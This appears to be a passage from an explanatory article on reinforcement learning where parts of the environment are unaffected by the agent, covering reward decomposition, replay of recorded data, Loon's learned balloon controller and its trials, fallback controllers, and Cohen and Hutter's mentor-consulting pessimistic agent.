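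A designer may not know which variables are exogenous, so Dietterich and colleagues wrote two algorithms to look for them in recorded data. The algorithms search for combinations of state variables whose next value, given their current value, is almost uncorrelated with the action or the rest of the state. A linear regression then predicts the reward from these combinations, and the agent learns from the difference between the actual and predicted reward.

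The phone network simulator was built by joining segments of five days of hourly data from 105 cells. The agent set the signal strength at which a phone may switch to another frequency band. With the exogenous reward removed, Q-learning converged in 165 steps. Ordinary Q-learning had made 73 per cent of the same improvement by then and needed another 90 steps for the rest. This speedup is useful, but far smaller than the factor of 25 in the example above.

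In a second test, they deliberately made the two parts of the reward cancel out. Removing the known exogenous part slowed learning, as the theory predicts. The two algorithms found another exogenous component that the team had not known about, which let them learn as fast as ordinary Q-learning.

The network agents were trained and tested in a simulator built from the same five days of data. The experiment therefore measures how fast they learned under familiar demand, and gives no evidence of how they would perform on a public holiday or in a storm.

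### Replaying the past

Like last winter's temperatures in the heating example, a record of river flow is a fair test of any new policy. Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, give the example of a reservoir whose water level changes by

next level = level + natural inflow − water released

An engineer with thirty years of inflow records can use this equation to calculate the levels a new release rule would have produced over those years. Comparing two rules on the same years also removes much of the effect of chance wet or dry seasons.

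The method needs a reliable equation for the part the agent influences, and the agent's actions must not affect the recorded part. In a reservoir with sloping banks, a higher water level means a larger surface and more evaporation, so the net inflow depends slightly on the release rule. Someone who sells a few shares can treat past prices as fixed, but a large sale pushes the price down. Maran and colleagues point to a model by Almgren and Chriss that subtracts the cost of this effect from the seller's reward, so the price record remains usable.

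A language model that uses web tools can face outside conditions that its actions don't affect and others that they do. If a search service fails at random times, a developer can log the failures and replay them to test any new policy. If the service blocks users who send too many requests, the failures depend on the agent's behaviour, so replaying the old log isn't a fair test. To test how well the model handles redesigned websites, the developer needs sites left out of training, because replaying saved pages measures performance only on familiar layouts.

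Replay can also favor lucky policies. If a designer tries a thousand trading policies on last year's prices, the best one will score well partly because it happened to suit that year's prices. Testing it on a year that wasn't used to choose it removes this advantage. However, the new year may still resemble the old one, so a good result does not show that the policy could survive a market crash.

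### Learning from one price change many times

Maran and colleagues turned the idea behind replay into a learning rule. They assume that the agent knows how its actions affect e, and has to learn only how x evolves. After seeing x change to x′, the agent updates its estimate for every possible e and every action a:

Q(e,x,a) ← (1 − α) Q(e,x,a) + α [ r(e,x,a) + Σ_e′ P(e′|e,x,a) max_a′ Q(e′,x′,a′) ]

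Each attempt has a fixed length, so there is no discounting, and the agent keeps separate estimates for each time step. In the share-selling task, the agent can hold from 0 to 100 shares and choose any holding in that range for the next step. It can therefore use one observed price change to update 101 × 101 = 10,201 estimates, whereas ordinary Q-learning updates one.

Their guarantee concerns regret, the total reward that the agent loses over K attempts compared with the best policy. Let |X|, |E| and |A| be the numbers of exogenous states, other states and actions, and H the length of an attempt. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the bounds are

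ordinary Q-learning: √( H⁵ |X| |E| |A| K )

the new rule: √( H⁵ |X| K )

In the share-selling task, the second bound is 101 times smaller. Because average regret per attempt shrinks with the square root of K, the new rule needs about 10,000 times fewer attempts to guarantee a given average regret. Maran and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid regret that grows with √(|X|K), because the agent must still learn how x behaves.

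The version of Q-learning with this guarantee adds a bonus to rarely tried actions so that the agent explores. The new rule has no such bonus because prices move the same way whether the agent buys, sells or waits, so the agent learns as much about them without exploring.

One test of the approach used a simulated taxi in a grid of 25 squares, where random traffic could block three places. A version that plans with an estimated model came close to the best policy within a few attempts, while UCBVI, a standard algorithm of the same type, needed thousands. But the new algorithm was given the map and UCBVI had to learn it, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from knowing the map and how much from knowing that the taxi's actions don't affect traffic. In the share-selling task, the new Q-learning rule converged within 10 to 100 attempts. PPO could reach a comparable return,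 but its learning was unstable.

In both tasks, the agent was trained and tested under the same random process. The method also requires the agent to observe x and store its values in a table.

### Steering a balloon with the wind

Replay is harder for a balloon because, although the wind is exogenous, a balloon that takes a different route meets different winds, and no record gives the wind at every place and height. Loon, a sister company of Google that used balloons about 20 kilometres up to provide mobile internet, faced this problem. Its balloons could not propel themselves sideways, but they could choose among the winds at different heights by pumping in air to sink, releasing it to rise, or staying where they were. Pumping drained the battery, which was a particular problem at night.

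In 2020, Bellemare and colleagues at Google and Loon described in *Nature* a learned controller designed to keep a balloon within 50 kilometres of a point on the ground. They trained it in simulation on historical winds with random noise added. In an independent commentary, *Autonomous balloons take flight with AI*, Osprey explains that the noise filled gaps in the sparse wind data and covered more of the winds that could plausibly occur. The reward was highest within 50 kilometres and halved with every further 100 kilometres, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *How to Drive a Balloon*. In *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Candido, Loon's chief technology officer, puts the training at tens of millions of simulated flight hours.

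This was domain randomisation applied to weather, and training did not optimise for the worst of the simulated winds. The variety of simulated winds and information about the current ones protected the controller. Each balloon measured the wind at its own height, and a Gaussian process, a statistical method, combined these measurements with the forecast. The estimate stays close to the measured wind near a recent measurement, but further away it returns to the forecast and its stated uncertainty grows.

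StationSeeker, the controller it had to beat, had been tuned by hand for years. *Loon Library* (Alexander, Alvidrez and colleagues, 2021), the company's account of its technology, describes how controllers of this family scored each height the balloon could reach. The score depended on how directly the wind at that height blew towards the target if the wind was well measured, and was a constant k if the wind was unknown. If k was 0.5, the balloon would leave a known wind that scored 0.4 and try an unknown one, but would stay in a known wind that scored 0.6. Close to the target, slow winds scored best.

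### The trials in Peru and over the Pacific

In July 2019, Loon flew two balloons near each other over Peru, one steered by an early version of the learned controller and the other by StationSeeker. The learned controller kept its balloon closer to the target throughout.

Because the result from one pair of balloons could have been luck, Loon ran a larger trial over the equatorial Pacific. It lasted 39 days, and balloons under the learned controller flew for nearly 3,000 hours, with an average of about three in the air at once. Candido reports that they stayed in range more often than balloons under StationSeeker and used less power. StationSeeker headed quickly for the centre, often overshot and had to turn back, while the learned controller let balloons drift within the permitted circle and saved power for when they left it.

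Sources give different figures for the improvement. *How to Drive a Balloon* states that in real flights the new controller was on target 7 per cent more often and used 4 watts less. AI Business, citing the *Nature* paper, reports a much larger gain of 3.5 hours a day, with StationSeeker in range 40.5 per cent of the time and the learned controller 55.1 per cent. *Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes the 55 per cent figure to real flights, but it more likely comes from simulation, since the reported difference in flight was much smaller.

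The flights are much stronger evidence than the simulations, because the balloons flew in weather that occurred after the controller was trained. But the conditions were favourable. Loon chose a place where StationSeeker already performed very well. Osprey says disturbances from higher latitudes brought a wider range of winds during the trial and probably helped, so the controller might struggle elsewhere. *Seasonal Station-Keeping* cites earlier simulations in which balloons' success varied significantly with region and season.

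Loon put the controller into normal service, including its commercial network in Kenya, before the company closed in 2021.

### Working out the current conditions

An agent that can find out which wind is blowing needs to allow only for its remaining uncertainty, not for every possible wind as a single cautious policy must. Loon's controller got information about the wind through its inputs, although its network did not learn during a flight.

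Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control*, showed that a balloon may not need a learned policy. Their controller plans a long series of moves using a model of the balloon and the wind, carries out the first few, and plans again from wherever the balloon ends up. To make a plan, it takes the best of several rough candidates and improves it in up to 100 small steps. One version estimates the wind by averaging the forecast with a local estimate corrected for forecast errors observed in flight.

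Each plan treats the estimated wind as exact. Alexander and colleagues report that Loon's own planners had done the same, and often chose routes that a small change in the wind could spoil. Pasetsky and colleagues rely on frequent replanning to correct such mistakes before they grow.

They compared their planner with Loon's controller in a public simulator that Greaves and Castro (2022) introduced in *The Balloon Learning Environment*. Given the same wind information, the planner kept the balloon in range for up to 24 per cent longer, or 1.8 more hours a day. It needed no training but much more computation in flight.

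These two figures imply that Loon's controller was in range for only about 7.5 hours a day, compared with the 13 that AI Business reports. The simulator may explain part of the gap. Its winds come from a neural network trained on historical data, and Greaves and Castro released a version of Loon's controller that was trained further for this simulator. The planner may therefore have beaten a controller that was flying in winds slightly different from those it was trained on. The planner's results also depend on simulated forecast errors, and real errors may be harder to correct.

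*Reinforcement Learning for Outdoor Balloon Navigation* describes another learned controller that combines local wind measurements with a forecast. After testing it in simulation, its developers flew a real balloon indoors in an artificial wind field that they controlled. The balloon came within a median distance of 23.4 centimetres of its target.

Adaptation of this kind works only if the agent can detect a change from its measurements before the change does harm, and if the new conditions last long enough for the agent to use what it has learned. For example, a forecast error is worth correcting if it lasts six hours rather than ten minutes.

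An agent with a fixed policy may also identify the conditions correctly and still not act well in them. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* cites Loon's controller as a typical example of an agent whose training stops before deployment, and argues for agents that never stop learning. It proposes judging them in hindsight by how much more reward they would have earned if they had switched to another policy in the situations they met. Estimating this requires some randomness in the agent's behaviour, which could be a problem for a balloon with little battery power. The measure also cannot be used to rank two agents, because each will have met different situations.

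### Handing over to a trusted fallback

Loon backed up the learned controller with a separate system that regularly estimated each balloon's chance of entering a no-fly zone. If the risk was too high, the fleet software switched the balloon to a controller used only to steer away from such zones. The balloon returned to its normal task once it reached a place where its chance of entering a zone after 12 hours was below 10 per cent.

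Loon treated large storms as temporary no-fly zones with a minimum safe height. The balloons flew well above the clouds, but turbulence and electrical activity could still damage them. The safe height was at least 60,000 feet wherever a satellite-based storm index was high within 100 kilometres.

The main navigation software ran in data centres on the ground, so the balloons had a fallback for lost communications. A balloon that lost contact kept to its last instructed height, protected itself from excess pressure and maintained a minimum battery charge. If it was out of contact for longer than a set time, for example three hours, it began to descend.

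A fallback needs early enough warning. Alexander and colleagues describe an excellent record of avoiding no-fly zones, but acknowledge that they could not guarantee this because wind forecasts were poor. Storms could also form directly beneath a balloon, leaving it no time to steer away, so it could only climb.

The fallback must also work from the state in which it takes over. A controller that steers a balloon by changing its height is of little use once the battery is flat, so it has to take over while there is still enough power. The risk threshold has to be low enough to leave the fallback time to act, but a low threshold also moves balloons away from their customers to avoid dangers that would never have arrived.

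### Asking a mentor

Both fallbacks deal with dangers that Loon's engineers had foreseen. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an idealised agent for dangers that nobody has described in advance. It can ask a mentor, either a person or an existing policy the designer trusts, to choose an action for it.

The agent begins with a possibly infinite list of world models and a probability for each. It updates the probabilities as it gains experience. At each step, it selects models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds β, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case return across those models. Like Gaskett's, this β sets the degree of pessimism, but the minimum is over models rather than the agent's next actions.

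Suppose three models have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.07, and many others share the remaining 0.03. Cohen and Hutter scale returns to lie between 0 and 1.

| Policy | First model | Second model | Third model | Worst case, β = 0.8 | Worst case, β = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New route | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Familiar route | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With β = 0.8, the agent needs to consider only the first two models, and it takes the new route. With β = 0.95, it must also consider the third model, and it takes the familiar route.

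An agent this cautious might never learn anything new, so it sometimes defers to the mentor. It draws one world model at random according to the current probabilities, and one model of how the mentor behaves. It uses them to calculate what the mentor would earn, and asks for help if that exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. If the mentor would earn 0.75, the agent's worst case is 0.6 and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent has a 7.5 per cent chance of asking. It always asks if its own worst-case value is zero.

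Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of asking the mentor falls towards zero. The performance lost to caution also shrinks, because the models that remain probable come to predict the true results of the agent's policy. In an ordinary robust MDP, the loss lasts as long as the designer keeps the same uncertainty set.

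Their main safety result is that, for any event in a class the designer fixes in advance, a high enough β makes the agent very unlikely ever to be the first to cause it. If no robot in a warehouse has ever started a fire, the agent will probably not start the first one, even if its designers never thought about fire. The same result applies to beneficial events, so some improvements will have to wait until the mentor tries them.

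Cohen and Hutter criticise earlier robust planning because it assumes roughly accurate knowledge of every transition, which an agent could get only by experiencing the failures it is supposed to avoid. They also see a risk in relying on a mentor to watch the agent and step in. A chemist who would never mix two substances by accident may not notice that a robot is about to do so. In their design, safety comes from the agent's pessimism, and the mentor only has to act sensibly when asked.

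The guarantees require the agent's list of models to include the true environment and its list of mentor models to include the mentor's policy. Observed rewards must also stay above some small positive number. Very broad lists make the first two assumptions easy to accept, but updating the probabilities then takes more computation than any real machine could do. A practical version would have to shorten the lists or approximate the probabilities, and the proofs cover neither change. The mentor must also be available whenever the agent asks, but a balloon that has lost contact with the ground may be unable to reach its mentor.
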